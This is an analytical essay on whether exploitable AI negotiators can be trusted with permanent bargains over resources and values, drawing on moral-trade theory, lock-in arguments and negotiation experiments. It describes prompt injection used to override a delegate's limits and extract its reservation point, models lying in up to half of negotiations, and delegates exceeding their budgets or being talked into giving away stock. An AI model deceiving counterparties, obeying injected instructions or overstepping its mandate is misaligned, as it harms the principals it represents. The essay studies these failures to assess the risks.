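# Can exploitable AI negotiators be trusted with irreversible bargains over resources and values?

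## What is being bargained over, and why anyone would delegate it

In a negotiation, two or more parties try to agree on terms that each prefers to no agreement. Often someone else negotiates on a party's behalf, as when a union official bargains for the members or a diplomat for a government. The person, group or state being represented is the principal, and the negotiator, human or AI, is the principal's delegate. The counterparty is the other side, including any delegate it sends.

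AI systems can now bargain too, and some researchers expect people to use them one day for much larger deals than a house sale. They have in mind value bargains, in which groups with different moral or political aims divide resources or agree on what anyone may do with them. Those resources could include other star systems. Some of these settlements might be impossible to undo, and an AI negotiator, like a human one, can get a worse deal against a cleverer or less scrupulous opponent.

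### The arithmetic of a deal

Suppose the owner of a plot of land would sell for no less than $60,000, and a buyer would pay no more than $100,000. Those figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Every price from $60,000 to $100,000 lies in the bargaining zone, and a sale at any of them creates a surplus of $40,000, the two sides' combined gain over no deal. The price determines only how they split it. At $80,000, each side gains $20,000. At $65,000, the owner gains $5,000 and the buyer gains $35,000.

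Suppose the owner's delegate usually gets 80 but gets only 68 from a buyer who bluffs well. The difference of 12 measures the delegate's exploitability, which is how much worse its terms become when the counterparty is more capable or actively manipulates it. The owner has lost 30% of the surplus, but she may never notice, because she is still better off than if she had kept the land. If the buyer talks the delegate down to 55, the deal leaves her worse off than if she had sent nobody.

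Negotiations usually cover more than price. If moving out a month early costs the owner 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer, adding the early move to the contract raises the surplus from 40 to 48. The extra 8 exists only because the owner and buyer care about different things. Groups with rival values might have something to offer each other for the same reason.

### Trading across moral disagreement

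*Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), illustrates this with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to start giving 1% of her income to the same cause if Paul gives up meat. For a small sacrifice each, she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and he gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other whether they have kept to it.

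Ord's definition covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible, including Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat. For value bargains, the narrower sense of an exchange that each side judges better by its own moral view matters more. Two sides can make such an exchange even if they directly oppose each other on an issue. Ord imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and the other about to give the same amount to a gun-control charity. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their gifts cancel out, so they send it there.

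The default is what happens if nobody trades, and it serves as the baseline for judging a deal, as the reservation points did in the land sale. A party's "moral surplus" is how much better an arrangement is than the default on that party's moral view. Ord leaves the haggling to bargaining theory, but he warns that the parties may lose a considerable portion of the possible surplus depending on how they negotiate.

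He also thinks that lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping off meat, and receipts, inspections or money in escrow can help with that. She also needs to know that he would not have given up meat without the deal. Contract law can't help her there, and Paul himself may not know. A counterparty that hides its real plans can therefore exploit the other side by selling a concession it would have made anyway, a risk mostly absent from an ordinary land sale.

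*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to a much larger conflict, in which two camps race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitat. Each camp has an even chance of winning, and the winner will impose its values on everything within reach. If victory is worth 100 to either camp and defeat 0, continuing to fight has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and species diversity than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists will miss least, and the ecologists might still consider the result about 60% as good as complete victory. Both camps would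 then get about 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

The reservation points in this example are only estimates of each side's chance of winning. Tomasik accepts that such bargains therefore give more to the powerful. Relying on estimates also makes a delegate exploitable. If the welfarists could persuade the ecologists' delegate that its side had only a 30% chance, the delegate would sign for anything above 30 and report a gain. Also, not all values favour compromise. An agent for whom value grows with the square of its resources would prefer an even chance of everything (worth half the maximum to it) to a guaranteed half (worth a quarter). Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare.

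Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most ambitious claim for moral trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to very capable AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. Humanity could reach one of those futures if nearly everyone came to hold the correct moral view and acted on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen. Longer reflection may deepen moral disagreement, and someone who learns the correct view may not care to follow it. They find it more plausible that a minority, perhaps a very small one, will come to hold the correct view and act on it, and then trade with everyone else.

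In one proposed example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve both views. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

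MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think this makes a very good future likely. Groups that value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first have less reason to trade, threats between groups with different values could destroy much of the gain, and a majority might ban what a minority values most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at about 5–10% of what it could be. The essay also distinguishes between the gains that trade brings to all views and the gains that go to the correct one. This distinction matters a good deal if delegates differ in skill, because trade might create an enormous surplus while the group with the best values gets very little of it through poor representation.

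### Why a settlement might be permanent

Victoria and Paul can walk away, treaties lapse and governments fall, so a settlement meant to last forever would ordinarily deserve some scepticism. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the main argument for taking one seriously. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

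The argument begins with how to preserve the founders' intentions. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its founders would have thought about cases they never imagined. An AI system could spend a long time learning exactly what the founders wanted, including in hard cases, and later officials could consult a stored copy of it. Digital error correction makes copying mistakes extremely unlikely even over billions of years, and keeping copies in many places would protect against any local disaster.

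The institution would also need loyal workers. Institutions have always depended on people, who have desires of their own and eventually die. AI systems could do all the work instead. Their goals might shift as they learned about the world, but the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original to rule on difficult questions, keep retesting the systems in daily use, and take majority votes among many of them. Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it protect itself, it could field enough loyal AI systems to stop any rival from arming. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

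Their argument is about what is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They consider the steps on memory and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems can be made loyal and kept loyal. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. He may be right, but people could come to regret an agreement long before then.

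This condition is usually called lock-in, meaning that later people could not change it even if they wanted to. It might result from negotiation as well as conquest. Groups that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems that embody their compromise, then give those systems the means to enforce it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes a version in which two countries align all their military and law-enforcement AI with a treaty, and each verifies that the other has done so. Rivals who could never have relied on each other's promises could then sign. But the enforcement that makes the treaty credible would also make any mistakes in it hard to correct.

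"Irreversible" covers at least three situations. In one, the physical results of a bargain cannot be undone. If many groups send settlers into space in different directions, coordination among them may become permanently infeasible, according to the Forethought paper on lock-in. An ecosystem that one side has traded away and the other has dismantled may also be impossible to restore.

In other cases, a bargain could be reversed, but something prevents it. The parties to an AI-enforced treaty might all come to regret a clause, yet the enforcement system they built could still hold them to it. Drafting can make a large difference, because founders can design an institution to resist all changes except a few kinds they approve of, such as those made by democratic vote.

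A bargain can also be irreversible because reopening it is too difficult, even if nothing forbids a change. The Forethought essay on path-dependence argues that if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them in the first allocation can keep them indefinitely. The owners might sell, but nobody could force them to. Distance also makes bargains hard to reopen. Tomasik calculates that delegates from the far edges of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and its decisions would take as long to travel back. He concludes that the easiest time to divide space is before the first self-replicating probes leave. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some bargains appeal to both sides only while neither knows who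 will come out ahead, so these may have to be made even earlier.

### Why a principal would send an AI

With so much at stake, a principal might prefer to send a trusted person. One reason to send an AI instead is the size of the negotiation. Ten open issues with five possible outcomes each make nearly ten million different packages, and 193 states form 18,528 pairs, any of which could strike a side deal. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel at which Gabriela Ramos said that the work behind UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI meant processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries. A settlement over the long-term future would presumably involve more parties and more issues.

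Speed is another reason to delegate. Computer hardware passes signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons do, and if AI also accelerates technology and conflict, events could overtake human negotiators early in the talks. A principal whose counterparty has already sent an AI is under even more pressure to do the same.

Delegation could also help parties reach agreement without revealing their secrets to each other. In the land sale, neither side wants to reveal its reservation point, and two good bluffers can fail to agree even though the bargaining zone is 40 wide. Forethought has sketched a system in which each party's AI delegate gives private information to a neutral mediator, which uses it to find complicated bargains in minutes. But an exploitable delegate could leak that valuable information.

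Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The classic worry, which economists call the principal–agent problem, is that the delegate has aims of its own. Exploitability is a separate weakness, because even a perfectly loyal delegate can be out-bargained. Tomašev and colleagues argue that trust should match what a delegate can do, and that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter controls than reversible ones. They add that when results are hard to verify, the task needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A permanent bargain over values is about as hard a case as their scheme allows, since nobody can undo it and the parties disagree about what would count as success.

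Whether an AI negotiator can be trusted therefore depends on the alternative, which might be a human delegate, who can also be fooled, or waiting, or signing nothing at all. It also depends on the deal. A landowner who loses 12 on one sale can hire a better delegate for the next, but a group that signs away most of its share of the future has no next sale. Small losses that accumulate over many bargains may leave a group no better off than that. Finally, it depends on the safeguards. A principal can give its delegate a mandate with fixed limits, require ratification before any text binds, have other AI systems examine the draft, or let the settlement take effect in stages. Each safeguard slows bargaining or loses some deals, and each has to work even when the other side has the cleverer delegate.

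## How AI negotiators lose value to the other side

Researchers have tested AI delegates in negotiations over second-hand goods, phones, houses and wholesale supplies, but not yet over anything like the division of star systems. Most of these tests work like the land sale. The researchers know both reservation points, or at least what the same goods fetched under a different delegate, so they can estimate how much a weaker delegate lost.

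### When one side has the better model

The most lifelike test, described in *Project Deal* (2026), took place in December 2025 at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Each employee got $100 to spend and a Claude delegate. The delegates advertised and haggled in the company's chat channels, and could not check with the employees before closing a deal. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

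Anthropic ran three copies of the market alongside the real one. In the real market and one of the copies, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed until the end. Because the same people offered the same goods each time, Anthropic could compare the prices the same item sold for under different delegates.

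Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so having the weaker model cost a person roughly an eighth of the average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same seller and buyer both times. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and rival buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Much of Haiku's loss on the ruby therefore came from asking too little at the start.

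Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. Part of that gap probably reflects differences in the goods, since Haiku buyers paid only $2.45 more on a like-for-like basis. Anthropic also notes that Opus may have been better at finding promising trades, in which case the estimates overstate its bargaining skill.

The employees mostly did not notice this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher.

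With only 28 people, a 17–11 split could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence either way about whether people could tell the difference. The two markets also left people with different goods, and someone who got a book she really wanted might sensibly prefer that result even if she overpaid by $3. Still, these employees could see how the same market had turned out under other delegates, which principals rarely can. The landowner sees one price and has no parallel sale to compare it with.

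*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar gap with older models. It had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiate sales of real electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The baseline was a set of negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of which was then replaced with a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1–2% more than the baseline. Weak sellers did much worse, with GPT-3.5 bringing in 14% less and two small Qwen models about 7% less.

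The percentages that Zhu and colleagues report as sellers' lost profit are falls in the sale price, so they understate the damage. Suppose a product costs the seller 80 and would normally sell for 94. A price 14% lower is about 81, so the seller's gain drops from 14 to about 1. The comparison is also weak because it uses only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and because the average price was about $1.4 million, so the results must depend heavily on the most expensive items.

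### A delegate that misunderstands its principal

One participant in Project Deal bought the same model of snowboard he already owned. His AI delegate had correctly guessed his taste but had no information about what he owned. The other side had not out-bargained it. This kind of loss differs from exploitability because it would occur even with a perfectly fair counterparty.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, directly measured how well AI delegates understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to trade for a book they would like better. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the delegates' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs. A typical delegate therefore got about 27 of the 45 pairs right,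 compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

The delegates traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for such a short interview, and it probably is. A longer interview might fix much of the shortfall for books. That would be harder for a group whose members disagree about what they value, or one that has never had to choose between, say, preserving a species and preventing suffering. A delegate that is unsure how much its principal cares about something is also easier to talk into giving it away.

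Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did, as it had in Project Deal, where some people asked for a friendly delegate and others for one that would lowball. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions, and buyers who asked for aggression paid no less than anyone else.

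### Tactics that work on AI delegates

Instructions can still matter. Most people in Project Deal gave a remark or two about tone, whereas entrants in a competition at MIT wrote whole strategies. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which was modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Each entrant wrote a prompt for an AI negotiator, and every negotiator bargained with the others in scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their negotiators took part in over 180,000 negotiations.

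Warmer delegates got better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that dominant delegates were especially good at claiming value. These are correlations between prompts and results, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. Warmth may have helped by keeping talks from collapsing, which would benefit both sides. But if it led the other delegate to make concessions, a counterparty could fake warmth to get them.

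Some entrants used prompt injection, a tactic with no close human equivalent. One side writes a message that the other side's model treats as an instruction rather than as a statement from an opponent. A delegate that follows the message might reveal its reservation point or accept terms it had orders to refuse. The message could also override any limit that exists only in the delegate's instructions.

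AI negotiators often lose value by revealing private information when the other side asks for it. Zhu and colleagues told AI buyers not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many did as soon as the seller asked. The sellers then made offers close to that number, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. This is a form of anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final price towards it. The stronger models in the test (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and the two DeepSeek models) never overpaid in this way, but all the others sometimes did when their budgets were large.

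Buyers with large budgets also stopped bargaining sooner. They tended to accept any price within the budget, as if the limit were a target, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. If the landowner tells such a delegate that she would accept 60, it may stop trying once the buyer offers 61. She could name a higher figure to make it bargain harder, but then it might reject an offer she would gladly have taken. For the same reason, if a group could accept large concessions in a value bargain, its delegate might make them without getting anything in return.

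*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly AI delegates finish. It covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between buyers and sellers, using nine models from three providers. Talks lasted about 3.1 rounds on average in the main test, where delay was costly, and about 4.1 when delay cost nothing. Short talks can still be good, especially if waiting is expensive, but a delegate that rarely goes past the fourth round has little time to discover whether the counterparty is bluffing.

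Some delegates fail to walk away when they should. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers a budget below the seller's cost, so the right move was to leave without a deal. Buyers run by weaker models often kept pushing for a discount until they hit the limit of 30 rounds, even after the seller had named its lowest price. Others overspent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a delegate that was given $500 to buy an iPhone, negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900, and bought it. Across all budgets, the smallest Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. When the same Qwen model was the seller and the buyer had a very low budget, it sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time.

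Bargaining skill did not guarantee that a model would stay within its budget. o3, the strongest negotiator overall, still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%, though it also closed relatively few deals. A 2.7% rate might be tolerable for a shop that makes thousands of small purchases, but it would be alarming for a delegate authorized to sign one permanent treaty.

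The crudest weakness is credulity, and the best evidence for it comes from people who set out to cause trouble. An early version of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop, where employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Wall Street Journal journalists talked another AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports. These are anecdotes, and neither shop had strong safeguards. But the losses were far larger than any in the controlled experiments, and giving away all the stock is a different kind of failure from losing an eighth of the price.

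Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* found similar results in a simulated market where AI delegates represented customers and businesses. Leading models did well under ideal conditions, but their results got worse as the market grew. Some attempts at manipulation succeeded, and the models showed a bias towards speed, which rewards a seller for answering quickly instead of offering the best terms.

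### When both sides know more

The evidence is mixed on whether leaking a negotiator's reservation point hurts that negotiator and helps the other side. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, mostly against copies of themselves, and varied only how much the delegates knew about each other.

In one game, two delegates hold different stocks of two goods, and each prefers the good that the other has more of. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 knew only their own values, they swapped one unit for one and captured half of the possible gains. When each also learned which good the other preferred (coarse disclosure), they swapped two for two and captured all of the gains. When each learned exactly how much the other valued both goods (full disclosure), one delegate gave up one unit and took two in return. It did better for itself, but the combined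 gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

That example was hand-picked and goes against Sonnet 5's average, which rose from 72% of the possible gains under coarse disclosure to 86% under full disclosure. Full disclosure reduced the gains from 98% to 91% for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse when exact values were disclosed, and all three of these models made more counteroffers that increased their own share while shrinking the total.

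A second game is almost identical to the land sale. Erdogan and colleagues score each result with the formula

$$W = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

where *v* is the most the buyer would pay, *c* is the seller's cost and *p* is the price. An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. In the land sale, where *v* is 100 and *c* is 60, a price of 80 scores 1 and a price of 68 scores 0.64. When the delegates learned each other's exact figures, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. A low average can reflect lopsided deals, failed talks or both.

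Both sides had the same information in these games, so a low score does not mean that a better-informed delegate took advantage of the other. But the results make it hard to give principals simple advice about secrecy. Revealing their values to a delegate running on GPT-6 Sol might lead to a fairer price, while revealing them to a delegate running on Grok 4.7 might ruin the talks. Keeping everything secret would also reduce the surplus in a value bargain, because that surplus depends on finding out what each side cares about least.

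Some of the lost value goes to neither side. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. For Claude Opus 5.5, full disclosure cut the gains from 95% of the maximum to 64%, because buyers offered too little and sellers asked too much, so mutually beneficial trades never happened. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a related problem when several people shared something such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate delegate than when one AI served everyone. Some delegates overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about what they wanted. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the shared budget. But groups with rival values may be unwilling to accept a common leader, which is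 one reason they would send separate delegates.

### Whether newer models are harder to exploit

In Zhu and colleagues' test, the models that overpaid or broke their budgets most were generally the oldest or smallest. Across six Qwen models, the larger ones also got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar trend among Google's Gemini models but no consistent link between size and bargaining performance across all the models tested.

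The gaps between models also remain large. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated business for a year, including haggling with suppliers. It scores the share of each bargaining range that a model keeps, with 1 meaning that the model pushed the supplier down to cost. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.81 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.60. Every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the talks it finished with honest suppliers, so the models differed far more in the terms they got than in whether they got a deal. Which of six bargaining styles the supplier used made much less difference than which model was negotiating.

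The models' terms apparently got worse as they kept dealing with the same supplier. When buying the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid more than they would have if the prices they had won had come in random order. The toughest honest suppliers made up 11% of the list but received 4.8% of the money. The models may have been avoiding hard bargains, or just shopping sensibly.

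Training in negotiation can matter more than general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly small Qwen model trained as a buyer, with rewards based on the terms it got. On 128 new test cases, each run four times, it captured 84% of the bargaining range. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model overall, captured 44% with its reasoning set to high, and other large models did worse. The Qwen model had trained against a simulated seller, so some of its advantage may have come from learning how that seller behaved and might disappear against a different one.

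A determined counterparty would try to learn its opponent's habits. If an AI negotiator runs on a publicly available model, the other side can run its own copy and practise against it thousands of times before the talks begin. A human negotiator's opponents can study her past deals, but they can't rehearse against her. This would make a well-known model a risky choice for an important bargain even if it had the best average score.

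A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models may clarify which models win and why. The university announced the analysis in December 2026 but did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

Present evidence suggests that upgrading an AI negotiator protects it from blunders, but there is little sign that the stronger side's advantage is disappearing. The other side can upgrade too. A group that could afford only last year's model might, like the employees represented by Haiku, get worse terms and think them fair.

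### From flea markets to permanent bargains

The results of these experiments could be too pessimistic because the sums at stake were small or imaginary. Project Deal involved real goods, but most were inexpensive, and people had little reason to protect a $12 purchase from manipulation. A principal with a galaxy at stake would test the delegate for months, give it far more information and watch it closely. Anthropic says that the lack of human involvement in Project Deal was not a model for how to use such delegates in practice.

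Other features of the experiments make the results too optimistic. The employees were trading with colleagues, and one asked his delegate to be nice because he did not want to seem like a haggler. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially adversarial. In most simulations, the opponent was another general-purpose model with ordinary instructions to get a good price. The tungsten cubes and the live fish suggest how much worse a model can do when someone tries hard to exploit it, but nobody has measured how a leading model fares in a long negotiation against a well-prepared team of experts.

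Many delegates in the experiments could also turn to another trading partner, which may not be possible in a bargain over values. In the MERIT study, every model got worse results as a buyer when it faced a monopoly. Groups dividing the long-term future would have nobody else to bargain with, so each group's outcome would depend heavily on its position if talks failed. A delegate that misjudged that position could lose far more than one that haggled badly over the price of a phone.

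The largest difference is that a price is easy to check. A researcher who knows that the seller would have accepted 60 can see what the buyer lost by paying 70. There may be no such figure for a promise to leave part of space untouched, or to give up a practice that one side finds abhorrent. Some of the most worrying tactics would not appear in a price test. A counterparty might persuade the delegate to concede now by arguing that the delegate's principal would, on reflection, come to share the counterparty's values. Or it might demand something in return for a concession that it had always planned to make, which is the problem Ord raised about moral trade. Experiments on haggling give no estimate of how often either tactic would work.

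These results also don't show whether the principal should have sent an AI, because the seller who lost an eighth of the price when Haiku negotiated for them might have lost as much by haggling in person.

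## Are human negotiators any harder to exploit?

A principal who keeps AI out of the talks has to send a person instead, and people make serious mistakes too. The most direct comparison of human and AI negotiators so far comes from business-school classrooms.

### Trained students against AI models

For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted cases from MBA negotiation courses and gave them to both students and AI models. In each case, two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has private instructions that state what every possible term is worth to them and what they will get if the talks fail. The researchers can therefore calculate how much surplus a deal creates and how the two sides split it.

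In one case, a firm and a short-term consultant negotiate salary, signing bonus, housing costs, start date, office and division. The consultant would rather have money up front than the same amount as salary, and the firm cares a lot about the office and division. Good trades can therefore increase the surplus, as the early move did in the land sale. On average, 23 pairs of students captured 87.4% of the maximum surplus.

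The researchers then had two copies of each model negotiate the same case. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students, and the other four did not differ significantly from them.

Weaker models negotiated much better when given two planning components, one to track the talks and estimate what the other side wanted, and one to set goals and tactics for each round. With both, no model did significantly worse than the students.

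| Share of maximum surplus | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The models' averages include only talks that ended in a verified agreement, which makes some models look better. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a verified agreement in all 20 of its talks without planning but in only 12 of 20 with planning. If the other eight counted as no deal, its average with planning would be about 52%.

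These scores measure how well two similar negotiators cooperate. To compare how well people and AI bargain against each other, students also negotiated with GPT-5. In the first case, a student was selling a small property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. Across 68 sessions, the students kept 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 60.3%. In the land sale, that would mean a price of about $76,000 instead of $80,000. GPT-5 beat the students both with and without planning. But the students were always the sellers, so some of the gap may have come from the role.

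The second case was a job offer with seven issues. The researchers assigned roles at random, and the students had just been coached to trade one issue against another. The students took 53.8% of the surplus across 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Since the case, the coaching and the assignment of roles all changed at once, it is hard to say what closed the gap.

All the students came from one school, although Zhu, Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models might well do better. I am more cautious about the other models, because the researchers started with 326 and screened out any that could not reliably walk away when no deal was possible.

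In the screening case, money could not settle the negotiation. A developer wants a landmark house for commercial redevelopment and needs to keep the plan secret, while the family that owns it will sell only if it stays residential and the buyer discloses everything. Weaker models often kept haggling over the price or tried to obscure the conflict. A delegate bargaining over values would need to recognise such limits on both sides. A model that treats every objection as a request for more money could sell something its principal would never have sold.

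### Similar totals, different habits

Two negotiators can earn the same amount and still be very different to bargain against. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values of between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and kept the value they gained.

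The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of AI models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents, simple programs written for this one game. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of values that each other player might place on the chips. If a player turns down two red chips for one blue, the agent rules out every value at which that player would have gained from the trade. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, allowing for the chance of refusal.

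The Bayesian agents created the most surplus, reaching 74% of the optimum in the simplest version of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. But people mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, while the models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. Other players rarely refused the models' offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and other players often refused.

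Each group played only against its own kind, so the study doesn't show how people would have fared against the models. Still, a habit of offering five for one does limited harm among equally generous players but could be ruinous against a greedy one. The Bayesian agents are vulnerable in a different way because they assume that others accept any trade that immediately benefits them. A player could mislead them by refusing a few good offers.

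In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues found another difference between people and the four language models they tested. People adjusted their offers smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models fixed on the extremes of the bargaining zone, regardless of how much leverage they had. A delegate that does this may lose a deal when its position is weak, and a counterparty that knows where it will start can plan around it. Shah and colleagues also found that better models negotiated no better, which seems to conflict with the large gaps between models in PieArena. This may be partly because Shah and colleagues measured the pattern of offers, while PieArena measured the value of the final deal.

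### How often the models lie

A principal has to worry about lies from the other side and perhaps about lies from its own negotiator. PieArena had AI judges look for deception in negotiations between models, without knowing which model they were reading, and checked the judges against human annotators. Without planning, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 22.6% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Grok 4.

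Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in cases with several issues to 50.4% in the price-only case, and o4-mini's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can discuss only price relies on claims that nobody can check, such as high costs or a rival quote. A group's account of what it holds sacred would be at least as hard to check.

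Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. Compared with equal lie rates, lying 100 percentage points more often than the opponent was associated with a gain of about 3.2 percentage points of the surplus, or $1,300 in the land sale. This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways. Grok 4 took an average of 52% of the surplus while lying fairly rarely, so deception was not necessary for a good result.

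### What people get wrong

Most people begin a negotiation believing that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own, as Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* (1990). Researchers call this the fixed-pie error, because people who make it treat the surplus as a pie that the parties can divide but not enlarge. Many people correct this belief as they talk, usually within the first few minutes, and those who correct it early earn more than those who correct it late.

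Human negotiators sometimes fail to agree even when both sides want the same thing. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues and had identical preferences on two of them. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators missed the outcome they both wanted on at least one of those two issues. For example, an employee who wants more training might ask for only a little because she assumes her employer will resist, when the employer also wants her to have more. Negotiators who did agree on the shared preference often thought they had beaten the other side.

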